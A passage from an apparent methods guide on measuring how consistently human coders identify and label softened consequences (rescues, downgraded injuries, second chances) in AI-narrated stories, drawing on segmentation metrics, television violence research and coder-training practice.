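Once two coders have divided the same text, researchers need to measure how much their divisions differ. Suppose coders A and B split the climber's five sentences into passages, and A groups the sprained wrist with the fall while B groups it with the bandage.

| Coder | Passages | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3, 4, 5 | After sentences 3 and 4 |
| B | 1–2, 3–4, 5 | After sentences 2 and 4 |

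The coders agree on one boundary and differ by one sentence on the other. Cohen's kappa, calculated over the four places where a boundary could go, counts this near miss as disagreement. The coders match at two of the four places, which is the agreement expected by chance given how often each coder marks a boundary, so kappa is 0.

WindowDiff, which Pevzner and Hearst, in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, proposed, slides a window along the text and counts how often the two divisions have different numbers of boundaries inside it:

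WindowDiff = windows with different counts ÷ all windows

A WindowDiff score of 0 means that no window differs. The window's length is half the average passage length in the reference division. If A's division is the reference, this rounds to one sentence, so each window covers one possible boundary. Two of the four windows differ, so the score is 0.50. B would have received a better score, 0.25, by leaving out the disputed boundary, because only one window would then differ.

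The passages here are unusually short, but the problem also appears in longer texts. Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, divided eleven lines of Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan" and found that a near miss and a complete miss both gave a WindowDiff of 0.22. WindowDiff is also poorly suited to comparing two coders of equal standing, because one coder's segmentation has to serve as the reference.

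Fournier's alternative uses boundary edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one division into the other. The calculation has three steps:

1. Match the boundaries that both coders put in the same place.
2. Pair any remaining boundaries that are one place apart, as near misses.
3. Count each boundary still left over as a full miss.

Boundary similarity is then the average score, where a match earns 1, a near miss 0.5 and a full miss 0. For A and B,

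boundary similarity = (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75

If B had left out the disputed boundary, the result would be 0.50, so the measure rightly treats an omission as a worse error than a near miss. The half point for a near miss follows Fournier's worked examples. The general formula in the same paper would give a near miss no credit, so researchers should state which version they used.

Boundary similarity can also serve as the observed agreement in a chance-corrected coefficient. It replaced an earlier measure from *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (Fournier and Inkpen, 2012), which divided by the number of places where a boundary could go, so long stretches without boundaries raised the score. When five groups of students divided chapters of Wilkie Collins's novel *The Moonstone*, the earlier measure gave coefficients of 0.83 to 0.94, while boundary similarity gave 0.18 to 0.40. The lower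 values are more believable because some students placed boundaries far more often than others.

### Comparing marked passages and their labels

The boundary measures above ignore labels and assume that coders divide the whole text. In a softening study, coders may mark only some passages and label each one. Suppose coder A marks sentences 2 and 3 as a rescue, coder B marks only sentence 2 as a rescue, and both mark sentence 5 as a second chance.

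Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing keeps the familiar form, 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ, but measures disagreement by length. When two marks overlap, their disagreement is the length that only one of them covers, plus the length of the overlap if the labels differ. A mark that overlaps with nothing counts as twice its own length. Here the two rescue marks differ by one sentence and the two second-chance marks are identical, so the average disagreement is

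Dₒ = (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5

The expected disagreement comes from sliding every mark past every other mark, whoever made it, and averaging the results. For two marks of lengths *a* and *b*, the total disagreement over *a* + *b* positions is *a*² + *b*², plus *ab* if their labels differ. Adding this up for all six pairs of marks gives 27, over 15 positions:

Dₑ = 27 ÷ 15 = 1.8

alpha = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.72

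If B had labelled sentence 2 a downgraded injury instead, alpha would fall to 0.48. A version of alpha that ignores labels gives 0.64 in both cases, so the lower value of 0.48 shows that the labels added to the disagreement. In Krippendorff's example the two versions give 0.49 and 0.52, so most of the disagreement there is about where the units are.

Measuring softening by length has a drawback, because a paragraph-long rescue would count for more than a one-sentence rescue. Mathet, in *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ Focused on Categorization*, gives a similar example from labelling names. "Barack Hussein Obama II" is four times as long as "Obama", but labelling it correctly is no more important.

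Gamma, from Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, compares whole units instead:

1. For each pair of marks by different coders, calculate how much they differ in position and in label.
2. Line up the marks that probably refer to the same event, with at most one mark per coder in each group. A mark without a partner is paired with an empty unit, at a cost. The best alignment is the one with the lowest total difference, which the method calls disorder.
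3. Randomize the annotations many times to find the disorder that chance would produce.

Gamma is then 1 − observed disorder ÷ expected disorder. For A and B, gamma would pair the two rescues and the two second chances, and the only disagreement would be where the rescue ends. If B had labelled the rescue a downgraded injury, gamma would still pair the two marks because of their position, but would count the different labels as a disagreement. Gamma also allows marks to overlap, which is useful when one passage resolves two dangers.

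A single gamma value doesn't show whether position or labels caused the disagreement. Mathet therefore added gamma-cat, which uses the same alignment but scores only the labels. It estimates how well the coders would have agreed if they had received the units in advance. It ignores missed events, so if coder A marks 100 events and coder B marks only 50 of them but gives those the same labels, gamma-cat shows perfect agreement. It may also overestimate agreement because coders probably skip the doubtful events. Researchers who report gamma-cat should therefore report gamma as well. *Inter Coder Agreement Measures*, by Mathet, Widlöcher and colleagues, provides free software for the gamma coefficients and for Krippendorff's.

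### How consistently do people divide stories?

People agree well on small grammatical units and much less on larger ones that depend on interpretation. Watahiki and colleagues' three annotators divided the interviews into clauses with a kappa of 0.80, calculated from boundary similarity. Turning one annotator's division into another's took 13 edits per 100 possible boundaries, compared with 85 for random divisions. Random divisions also scored a kappa of 0.30 rather than 0, so the 0.80 is a little less impressive than it looks. But the annotators' kappa was only about 0.17 for where each narrative began and ended.

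Agreement on labels fell in between, with an alpha of 0.41 for the type of clause and 0.45 for its role in the story. All three annotators agreed on only 10% of the clauses that any of them had labelled "resolution", the outcome that concludes a chain of events. That figure is rough because the final data had only 16 resolution clauses. An at-risk moment is more like a narrative span than a clause, because finding it depends on understanding the story. Good agreement on clauses is therefore weak evidence that coders will find the same at-risk moments.

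Annotators can also disagree with their own earlier readings. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert annotate three Sumerian myths three times each, with five weeks to ten months between readings. The expert divided each myth into segments and gave each one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The boundaries were more stable than the labels in every myth.

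| Myth | Boundary kappa | Label kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Gudea Cylinders | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Many of the changed labels had moved rather than disappeared. In two of the myths, labels began one step earlier or later from one reading to another about twice as often as chance would predict. Coders of softening could easily differ in the same way over the climber's wrist, which might belong with the fall or with the bandage.

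Language models from three families (Claude, Gemini and Qwen) annotated each myth ten times, with no consistent gap between families. Their labels, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, were more stable than the expert's and in some cases more stable than the boundaries the models drew. But the models repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited months, so the comparison can't show that models are more reliable readers.

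Shvets presents the work as a case study, and the pattern may be peculiar to this one reader, who read each myth only three times. The reader wrote the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity can't explain the unstable labels. But the scheme consisted only of label names, and a codebook with definitions and examples might have made the labels more stable. The two kappas are also not fully comparable, because relabelling a thirty-line segment changes thirty labels, but moving its start changes only two yes-or-no boundary judgements.

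### Can language models find the events?

GPT-3 was the first model tested on this task. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) asked it to copy out stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared its event boundaries with those that people had marked by pressing a key while listening.

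The 205 people who listened to "Pieman", a story of seven and a half minutes, marked between 3 and 86 boundaries on first hearing, with an average of 26. Averaging their responses gave a consensus of 19 boundaries, and GPT-3 found 23 events. GPT-3 was further from the consensus on a science-fiction story, where it found 139 events against a consensus of 30.

GPT-3's boundaries matched the consensus better than chance in all three stories. For the first hearing of "Pieman", GPT-3 differed from the consensus at 26% of sentence breaks, compared with 28% for the average listener. This comparison is weak evidence for GPT-3's accuracy, because a listener who marked no boundaries would have differed at only about 20% of the roughly 94 sentence breaks that the published figures imply.

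Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, repeated the task with GPT-4, LLaMA 3.0 and 20 human readers, using three passages from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*. They ran each model 20 times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. LLaMA marked too many boundaries at every temperature, while GPT-4 did so only at the highest. At the two lower temperatures, GPT-4's boundaries matched those of ten readers more often than another ten readers' boundaries did. GPT-4's runs were nearly identical, so pooling them added little noise, which may explain some of this advantage.

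These models are several generations old, but a newer model would not remove the main limitation for softening research. The instructions were to identify where one coherent situation ends and another begins. The climber's fall and rescue could easily count as a single event under those instructions, and a danger can begin partway through an event. A model that does this task well would still need a separate test of whether it finds the at-risk moments.

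### One agreed list or independent lists?

Researchers can have coders agree on one list of at-risk moments before labelling, or have each coder divide the text independently. Under the second approach, if coder A lists 40 moments and coder B lists 50, with 30 in common, the F1 between the lists is 0.67. If each coder then labels 24 moments as softened, A's rate is 60% and B's is 48%.

Now suppose the two coders discuss their differences, settle on a list of 48 moments and label the outcomes separately, with an alpha of 0.85. This alpha is easy to interpret because both coders labelled the same moments. But it doesn't measure their disagreement about which moments belonged on the list, and another pair of coders might have settled on a different one. The agreed list also may not show that one coder gave way to the other during the discussion.

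Independent lists show that disagreement, but they can hide disagreement about labels because the coders can compare labels only for the 30 moments they both listed, which are probably the clearest dangers. Matching rates can also be misleading. If A labelled 20 of 40 moments as softened and B labelled 25 of 50, both would report 50% even though they listed many different moments.

A study can combine the two approaches. Coders first divide a sample of transcripts independently, and the researchers report F1 or gamma for their lists. The coders then agree on a list for all the transcripts and label its outcomes separately, which gives an alpha for the labels alone. For the sample, the researchers should also report the softening rate from each coder's original list, because even a high alpha on the agreed list would not reveal a difference such as the one between A and B, whose rates range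 from 48% to 60%.

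## How does a coder decide that a consequence was softened?

Once coders have agreed on a list of at-risk moments, they decide which outcomes were too mild by judging how severe each depicted consequence was and how severe it should have been. American television researchers in the 1990s had coders make a very similar comparison between the injuries on screen and the injuries that the same violence would cause in real life.

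### The National Television Violence Study

Researchers at four universities monitored more than 8,000 hours of American television for this study between 1994 and 1997. Wilson writes in the encyclopedia article *National Television Violence Study* that the cable industry's trade association paid $3.3 million for it while Congress was considering several bills to regulate television. Krippendorff had already taken up reliability while coding television violence for the US Surgeon General's Office, because he and his colleagues expected opponents to question their results in congressional hearings.

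The researchers defined violence as physical force, or a credible threat of it, that someone intends to harm a living being. *Violence on American Television*, a thesis by Hwang (2001) that reanalyses the third year of data, describes the three units they used:

- An interaction is one perpetrator doing one type of act to one target. If a guard threatens the climber and then stabs her, that makes two interactions, because the type of act has changed.
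- A scene is a series of related violent acts without a significant break.
- A programme is the whole show.

Coders rated both the depicted harm and the likely harm in each interaction as none, mild, moderate or extreme. Depicted harm was the injury or incapacitation that the programme showed. Likely harm was what the same violence would do to an average-sized human in real life. The researchers subtracted likely harm from depicted harm to estimate how unrealistic the harm was. For example, a hammer blow that would kill a person but leaves a cartoon cat dazed might have extreme likely harm and mild depicted harm.

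Hwang analysed the interactions whose perpetrators were clearly good or clearly bad. About a third of these interactions showed unrealistic harm. The share was over half in children's programmes and between a fifth and a quarter in prime time.

Depicted harm corresponds to depicted severity, and likely harm corresponds to due severity with real life as the standard. The study is therefore a good precedent for downgraded injuries, but it is less useful for rescues and second chances. Its coders counted accidents only when they happened during violence, so they would have left out the climber's slip. They would have recorded the guards' approach as a credible threat, but not that the guards' mercy was surprising. The closest measure to a second chance was punishment, and Wilson reports that 71% of violent scenes contained no remorse, criticism or penalty. Coders did not rate how much punishment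 was due, however, so this figure does not measure how often second chances occurred.

The three units could also help coders handle the climber's bandage, which eases later trouble but not the injury itself. The television coders rated immediate harm for each interaction and lasting harm for the whole programme. Coders of softening could likewise record the sprained wrist and the later trouble it causes as separate variables. Another of the study's rules would help with delayed outcomes. Coders had to watch the next scene before coding rewards and punishments, because a hero may receive a medal only after the fighting stops.

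### How well did the television coders agree?

In the third year, 56 undergraduates coded the programmes. Each received about 40 hours of classes on the codebook and about 20 hours of laboratory practice in dividing programmes into units and rating them. Their training totalled roughly 3,400 hours, more than the 2,586 hours of television in the sample. They then coded alone. Every week for about twenty weeks, half of them coded the same programme so the researchers could check consistency.

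To measure agreement on the units, the researchers found the most common count of interactions in each test programme and calculated the share of coders who came within 20% of it. If the most common count was 10, counts from 8 to 12 qualified. Across 20 programmes, the median share was 68% for interactions and 78% for scenes. This test is lenient because two coders can both count ten interactions without picking the same ten. Even so, about a third of the coders typically failed it on interactions after 60 hours of training.

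For the ratings, Hwang gives the median coefficient across the 20 tests as 0.76 for depicted harm, 0.77 for likely harm and 0.70 for pain. Coders were thus about as consistent on what should have happened as on what did happen. This is encouraging for due severity, but the coders had an easier question. They judged what an act would do to an average person, which means the same in every programme, whereas due severity depends on each story's facts and rules.

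Harm was also one of the hardest things to rate. Hwang lists coefficients for 26 measures. Only six are below 0.80, and four of those are the measures of harm and pain. Coders reached 0.91 on whether the violence was justified and 0.90 on humour, which might seem more subjective. However, harm left more room for disagreement because it had four levels, while those two measures had only two options.

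Hwang does not name the coefficient behind these figures, so it is unclear how they compare with kappa. Wilson writes that "agreement or reliability" was at least 80 percent on nearly all measures, which suggests but doesn't confirm percent agreement. If 0.77 is percent agreement and coders used the four levels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.25 and kappa would be about 0.69. If 0.77 is already corrected for chance, it needs no conversion. Krippendorff's cut-offs allow only tentative conclusions from either value. Neither value reflects disagreement about units, because the researchers compared ratings only after coders had agreed on what they were rating.

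### Why a difference is less reliable than either rating

The study's measure of unrealistic harm is the difference between two ratings. A softening label is also a difference if researchers derive it from due and depicted severity. Each rating contains some error. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, such as variation in how serious the dangers are, but keeps the errors of both.

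Reliability in this context means the share of the variation in a rating that reflects real differences between moments. If the two ratings vary equally and their errors are unrelated, then

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is between the two ratings. Suppose each rating has a reliability of 0.77, and their correlation is 0.5:

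(0.77 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.54

If each rating has a variance of 1, then 0.77 of it is real and 0.23 is error. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The two errors make up 0.46 of that, which leaves 0.54 as real variance.

The reliability of the difference depends heavily on the correlation between the two ratings. With no correlation, the reliability would be 0.77, the same as for the ratings themselves. With a correlation of 0.7, it would be only 0.23. The correlation will be high when a model usually narrates fair consequences, because grave dangers then lead to grave injuries and small dangers to small ones. Coders make no more mistakes in that case, but they have fewer real differences to find. Rare labels lower kappa for much the same reason.

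The 0.54 is an illustration, not an estimate for the television study, because Hwang does not report the correlation between the two harm ratings and the study's coefficients may not measure reliability in the sense the formula requires. *Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) distinguishes agreement from correlation. If one coder rates every injury exactly one level higher than another, their ratings correlate perfectly but never agree.

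The errors may also be related, since the same coder usually gives both ratings. A coder who overestimates how much falls hurt may rate both severities too high, and the two errors then partly cancel. But a coder who knows the outcome may also lower the due severity to match it, which would hide softening. This is another reason to record due severity first.

### Two ratings or one question?

Researchers can ask coders directly whether an injury was downgraded, instead of subtracting the depicted severity from the due severity. Subtraction can turn small rating errors into false labels. Suppose each severity rating is right 80% of the time, one level too high 10% of the time and one level too low 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. Even when the outcome was fair, a coder would rate the depicted severity below the due severity 17% of the time.

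Requiring a gap of at least two levels would cut these false labels to 1%, but coders would then catch only 17% of one-level softenings. That loss is acceptable in a study mainly of deaths that turn into scratches, but not in a study of subtle softening.

A coder who answers the direct question can make finer distinctions than the scale allows. She may judge that the injury on the page and the injury that was due both lie near the border between two levels, with no real difference between them. Rating each injury on the scale might put them at different levels and so create a gap.

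But the direct question still requires her to judge both severities, and it leaves no record of either judgment. If coder A answers yes and coder B answers no, the researchers can't tell whether they disagree about the fall or about the wrist. With separate ratings, they might see that both coders gave the wrist a 2, while A gave the fall a 4 and B gave it a 2. They would then know the codebook needs a better rule for falls. They could also change the standard for due severity later without having anyone rate the injuries again.

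No published study has compared the two methods on softened consequences. The separate ratings are the better main record because they show where a codebook fails. At the end, coders can also answer directly whether the consequence was softened, and recheck any moment where their answer contradicts their ratings. To compare the reliability of the two methods, researchers would need to give each one to a different group of coders, because someone who has just rated a gap of two levels will probably answer yes to the direct question.

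### Which standard sets the due severity?

The television study used one standard, real life, for every programme. A model's story may offer at least three other standards. This table returns to the climber's fall, with her sprained wrist scored as 2 on the scale from 0 (unhurt) to 4 (dead). The genre, rule and damage record in the table are invented.

| Source of the standard | What it implies for the fall | Due severity | Softened? |
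|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world injury | Twelve metres onto stone kills or cripples | 3 or 4 | Yes |
| Genre convention | Heroes of comic adventures survive falls with bruises | 1 | No |
| Stated rule | "Any fall of more than ten metres is fatal" | 4 | Yes |
| Recorded damage | The fall cost 12 of her 40 health points | 2 | No |

**Real-world injury** is the standard that needs the least explanation, because coders already share a rough idea of what falls and swords do to people. It works less well for trolls and enchanted knights. Many real dangers also end harmlessly. *Unintentional injury depictions in popular children's television programs* found that only 26% of risky events led to an injury or other physical consequence. The other 74% were not all softened, since a child who runs across a road usually reaches the other side. A moment therefore counts as at-risk only if harm was due,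 not just possible.

When several outcomes are plausible, the codebook can set due severity at the mildest one that would need no explanation. For the climber's fall, that might be 3. This rule keeps coders from labelling ordinary luck as softening, but it can miss softening that shows up only across many narrations. Suppose a certain fall is fatal half the time, and a model narrates twenty such falls in which everyone survives with grave injuries. Under the rule, none of these outcomes counts as softened, yet the chance of twenty survivals in a row is about one in a million. Researchers can detect this pattern only by comparing the whole set of outcomes with what they would expect.

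**Genre convention.** In Hwang's data, about 90% of the violent interactions in children's programmes took place in fantasy settings, and most of the programmes were animated. Over half of those interactions showed unrealistic harm by the standard of real life. A viewer who knows cartoons would not expect the violence to kill a character, so a coder who judged by genre convention would not label many of these cases as softened.

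Conventions also differ between countries. *Television Violence in New Zealand* (King, Bridgman and colleagues, 2003) describes a study of a week of Japanese television in 1977. Excluding cartoons, 54% of violent incidents in Japanese programmes led to wounding or death, compared with 24% in imported ones. Good characters were almost never hurt in the imports, but in the Japanese programmes they were hurt or killed three times as often as bad characters. Coders who grew up with different traditions might well set due severity differently.

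Coders should infer the genre from the author's description of the world or the player's opening request, not from how earlier dangers turned out in the model's narration. Otherwise the judgment becomes circular, because a model that softens every consequence will make the genre look gentle, and its later rescues will then seem fair.

**Stated rules** fit the definition of due severity best, because that definition refers to the story's facts and rules. In a system like *Elsewise*, coders can quote the author's relevant rule. But most authors won't write a rule for every fall, and a vague one such as "actions have consequences" doesn't settle any particular case.

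A codebook should rank the standards for cases where they conflict. A sensible order is a specific stated rule first, then a recorded result that the model did not choose, then the genre if the author named one, and real life for everything else. A dice roll that the rule calls for counts as part of the rule. Coders should note which standard they used each time, so that researchers can recalculate the softening rate under a different standard.

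### Can a game log replace the coder's judgement?

Some game systems record damage as numbers, so it seems that nobody has to estimate how severe a consequence should have been. Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) built one such system, ChatRPG, which they describe in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*. In its second version, the narrating model can call three tools that change a character's health. One inflicts a wound of low, medium, high or extraordinary severity. Another heals on the same four levels, and the third resolves an exchange of blows, given each fighter's chance to hit and the severity of the damage.

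In their example, the player swings a sword at a castle guard's arm, hoping to disarm him. The model sets the severity of the damage to high. The battle tool returns 12 points of damage, which leaves the guard with 28 of his 40 health points. The model then narrates that the sword strikes the guard's shoulder, and that he winces but keeps hold of his weapon.

Whether a coder marks this injury as downgraded depends on how the codebook converts the log to a severity rating. "High" damage suggests a serious wound, but the guard lost only 30% of his health, which might correspond to a 2 on the severity scale. Researchers should therefore fix the conversion from health points to severity before coding begins. Coders will still have to rate the narration, which means deciding how bad a sword wound is when its only visible effect is a wince.

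The greater difficulty is that the narrating model chose the severity itself. Suppose it handles a twelve-metre fall by calling the wound tool with "low" and then narrates a bruise. The narration matches the log, but the consequence is far too mild. The model may also never call a tool, in which case the log has no record of the danger. Chen and colleagues found that models waive some required dice rolls, which suggests that such omissions happen.

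A log is still useful because it can show where the softening occurred. A coder first rates due severity from the situation, without seeing the log, and then compares three values:

| | Situation | Log | Narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened when choosing the damage | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Softened when describing the damage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first row calls for a change to how the system sets damage, and the second for a change to how it writes. The log would be a better standard if ordinary code rolled the dice and set the damage from fixed rules, because the model could not then choose a convenient number.

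### Decision rules for the three forms

Once a coder has found that a consequence is milder than it should be, she has to check whether something in the story explains it. The rules below are an untested starting point.

| Form | Label it softened if | Do not label it softened if |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Something prevents or reduces the harm, and no earlier turn established it | An earlier turn established the help, or the player obtained it by means that already existed |
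| Downgraded injury | The harm arrives, but the injury is at least one level below the due severity | Armour, a dice roll or a stated rule accounts for the milder injury |
| Second chance | Someone able and determined to do harm relents without a new reason | The character bribed, persuaded or outwitted them under the story's rules, or an earlier turn gave them a reason to relent |

When the narration rescues a character from a consequence, the coder should have to copy out the earlier sentence that prepared the rescue. If she can't find one, the rescue counts as unprepared. This makes disagreements easy to check, because another coder can read the same sentence. The sentence should come from a turn before the player chose to take the risk. Otherwise a rescue could count as prepared when the model mentions an awning in one sentence and has the falling climber land on it in the next.

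Coders will disagree most often about details that the earlier narration prepared for only vaguely. An earlier mention of market stalls in the courtyard makes an awning likely, but a mention of a busy town hardly does. One way to decide is to ask whether the player could reasonably have planned around the detail. For example, a player who knew about the stalls could have chosen to climb above them.

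A player can't earn a milder outcome just by announcing it. If she writes that the climber grabs an awning no one has mentioned, the awning is still unprepared, like the bazooka that appeared in AI Dungeon because the player insisted. A successful roll earns the rescue if the awning was already there and the rules allow a roll to catch it.

**Rescue or downgraded injury?** If a character falls onto an awning and only sprains a wrist, the awning and the sprain belong to the same at-risk moment, so they count as one softened moment. The coder labels it a rescue because the awning reduced the harm. She can add "downgraded injury" as a secondary label if a sprained wrist is too mild even for someone who landed on canvas. The secondary label records that the model softened the fall twice, without changing the softening rate.

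**Second chances** depend on what other characters want, which is harder to see than an injury. King and colleagues describe British research in which viewers' sense of whether a scene was violent depended partly on whether the victim deserved it. Coders may similarly find the guards' mercy natural because they like the climber. The codebook should tell them to consider only the guards' reasons. If an earlier turn established that the captain wants prisoners alive, it makes sense that the climber survives, but it is still odd that the guards release her with a warning.

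The psychologist Dan McAdams's scheme for coding redemption sequences identifies passages in life stories where a bad event leads to a good outcome. This is not enough to identify a second chance, which must also be unearned. For example, a character who bargains her way out of prison goes from a bad situation to a better one, but no consequence has been softened.

**Late explanations.** Sometimes the story explains a character's leniency only later. Two turns after the guards let the climber go with a warning, the captain might reveal that he is her uncle. A human author could have planned this from the start, but a model could also have invented it to repair an inconsistency, and the coder can't tell which from the text alone. The coder should label the warning as a second chance, based on what came before it, and mark it as "explained later". Researchers can then report the softening rate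 with and without such cases.

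## How are coders trained, and why do they still disagree?

Rules for labelling rescues, injuries and second chances are only useful if different coders apply them the same way. Training shows researchers whether coders do, and each disagreement may point to an unclear rule. *Guidelines for Establishing Reliability When Coding Narrative Data* (Syed and Nelson, 2015) treats reliability as an evolving process, not just an end product.

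### The training cycle

A typical cycle for a softening study would have eight steps:

1. The researchers draft a codebook.
2. Coders and researchers label a few transcripts together and explain their decisions aloud.
3. The coders label a pilot set of new transcripts separately.
4. The researchers calculate agreement, and only then do the coders compare and discuss their labels.
5. The researchers revise the codebook and record the date of each change and the reason for it.
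6. Everyone repeats steps 3 to 5 with new transcripts until agreement is high enough.
7. The coders separately label a fresh reliability sample with the final codebook. The study reports the agreement from this sample.
8. The main coding begins, with some earlier transcripts mixed in to check whether the coders' standards have changed.

*Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding language, says that two to four rounds of revision are not unusual. *From Variance to Invariance* (Huang, Weinig and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process for news stories about the causes of inflation. Three economics students coded a pilot set and discussed it after each round. Some errors came from guidelines that didn't clearly separate the categories, some from definitions with several reasonable readings, and some from annotators misunderstanding a sound definition. The researchers rewrote the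 guidelines and added categories. Four other students then sorted 488 articles by whether each one discussed the causes of inflation. Their alpha was 0.668, roughly Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

The reported agreement has to come from labels the coders gave before discussion. In the invented study, coders A and B disagreed on 14 of the 200 moments. If they discussed and resolved all 14, their kappa would rise from 0.59 to 1.00, but two other coders using the same codebook might still reach only 0.59.

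The transcripts also have to be new. *Achieving Reliability* warns that coders who see the same sample repeatedly will memorise the "correct" labels instead of following the revised codebook. Halpin, however, lets coders return to the same material after a revision, but notes Krippendorff's view that a new coder should apply the revised codebook. Krippendorff's advice is safer for the reported reliability figure, because if A and B have already argued about the climber's bandage, they will label it the same way next time even if the new rule is badly written.

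Trainers can undermine the reliability test by telling coders things the codebook doesn't say. If a trainer mentions that an awning counts only if an earlier turn established it, and the codebook omits this rule, the coders will agree with each other but nobody else will be able to reproduce their labels. *Achieving Reliability* therefore advises against giving coders any guidance that is missing from the written scheme, and recommends that the final second coder be someone who did not help develop the scheme.

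*Intercoder Reliability for Validating Conclusions Drawn from Open-Ended Interview Data* (Kurasaki, 2000) reports an average agreement of 0.90 among three trained coders on interviews about Japanese American identity. Two of them had conducted interviews and helped to write the codebook, and the third had checked the transcripts. The result shows that this team could apply its own categories consistently, but coders from outside the project might have found it harder. A codebook for softened consequences that other researchers will use therefore needs to be tested with such coders.

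### How many coders and how many transcripts?

Two coders are the minimum. Halpin suggests three to five where possible, in rotating pairs, so that A and B code the first transcript, B and C the second, and C and A the third. With only two coders, researchers can't tell which one is unusual when the two disagree about falls. A third coder helps to show that. Larger teams are harder to keep consistent.

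Halpin recommends having multiple coders label a larger share of the data when the material is complex or the coders are inexperienced, but sets no fixed sample size. *Achieving Reliability* suggests using at least 10% of the data for the final check, and closer to 25% for small datasets.

A sample set as a percentage can contain too few examples of a rare label. If rescues occur at 9.5% of at-risk moments and second chances at 1%, a 10% sample of 1,000 moments will contain nine or ten rescues and perhaps one second chance, which is far too few to tell whether coders can recognise a second chance. The researchers could add transcripts that probably contain more of them, but should then report agreement on those transcripts separately. Kappa tends to rise when a rare label becomes more common, so the enriched sample would make the coders look more reliable than they are on ordinary play.

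### Hiding the model and the prompt

Coders shouldn't know which model wrote a transcript, because their expectations can influence how they label doubtful cases. Suppose two models each produce 100 at-risk moments, of which 30 are clearly softened, 50 are clearly fair and 20 could go either way. A coder who has heard that the first model is too gentle labels 14 of its doubtful moments as softened, but only 6 of the second model's. The softening rates are then 44% and 36%, although the models behaved identically. If all the coders have heard the same rumour, they may share this bias and still agree well with each other.

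*Achieving Reliability* says that researchers should never tell coders what patterns they expect. This is practical advice, and the paper doesn't test how much difference it makes. In a study of softening, researchers can remove model names, standardise the formatting and shuffle the transcripts. Some models have a recognisable style, so it is also worth asking coders at the end to guess which model wrote each transcript. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

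The prompt is harder to hide because it may contain rules that coders need for judging due severity. Researchers can remove an instruction such as "be harsh with the player". But suppose they want to know whether a model softens less when its prompt says that falls of more than ten metres are fatal. If coders see this rule only with the transcripts from that prompt, they will know which prompt the model had and will judge those transcripts by a stricter standard. Giving coders the rule for every transcript avoids both problems, so a difference in the softening rate reflects the narration rather than a change of standard.

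### Detecting drift

A coder's standards can drift over weeks of work. For example, someone who has read two hundred gentle stories may start to see merciful guards as normal. Halpin recommends repeating the agreement check after every 25% of the data and reviewing a random sample of at least 10% of the remaining coded data.

Comparing coders' labels with each other can miss drift that the coders share. If two coders both become more tolerant of mild outcomes, their agreement may stay the same while the softening rate they record falls. The researchers can detect this with hidden repeats, which are transcripts from the first weeks that coders label again later without being told. The researchers then compare each coder's new labels with the old ones.

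Suppose a coder labelled 40 of 100 moments as softened in the first week. When the coder labels the same moments again two months later, 12 change to "not softened" and 2 change the other way, so the rate falls to 30%. Some changes are normal, as with the expert who labelled the same Sumerian myths differently months apart. But if the 14 changes were independent and equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would happen about 1% of the time. The coder has probably become more lenient and needs retraining, and the researchers should have the transcripts from the intervening weeks coded again.

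Repeat labelling works best with ordinary scenes, since a coder will remember an unusual one, such as a scene with a giant eagle. The random order of transcripts also matters. If the coder had labelled one model's stories in the first week and another's two months later, the drift in their labelling alone could have produced a difference of ten percentage points between the models.

### Which disagreements are real?

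Coders disagree even after careful training. The television coders trained for about 60 hours and still found harm difficult to rate. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), Aroyo and Welty (2015) trace disagreement to ambiguous material, unclear guidelines and differences between annotators. Later schemes are more detailed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews one that separates sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

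Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, went back over actual disagreements to find out what had caused them. Three annotators had answered a series of questions about what toxic Reddit comments implied. For 47 English comments, they reviewed their answers and classified each mismatch:

- An error was a mistake by one or more annotators.
- An orthogonal disagreement had different answers that were all correct.
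- A conditional disagreement followed from a different answer to an earlier question.
- A subjective disagreement came from different but valid readings.
- A disjunct disagreement fitted none of these descriptions, usually because an annotator rejected another's reading.

Depending on the question, all three annotators originally gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from errors and orthogonal answers rather than real disputes. But the annotators judged their own work, which may have made them generous, and the analysis covered only comments that they already agreed had a toxic implication. The proportions could be quite different for stories.

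Orthogonal disagreements also occur in narrative coding. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025), two experts sometimes disagreed on whether a news article focused on the villain or the victim when it discussed both at similar length. If the codebook had no secondary label, coders would face the same problem with the climber's fall, which may be both a rescue and a downgraded injury.

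A high overall coefficient can hide a label that coders interpret differently. In *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), annotators labelled climate claims by the disinformation narrative they contained, and pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.75 to 0.82. One label appeared 12 times, but no two annotators gave it to the same claim. Some annotators had applied it whenever a claim mentioned a topic such as deforestation, even if the claim was accurate. Researchers should therefore check agreement on each label separately, and then look at the individual moments on which coders disagreed.

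### Eight disagreements about the climber

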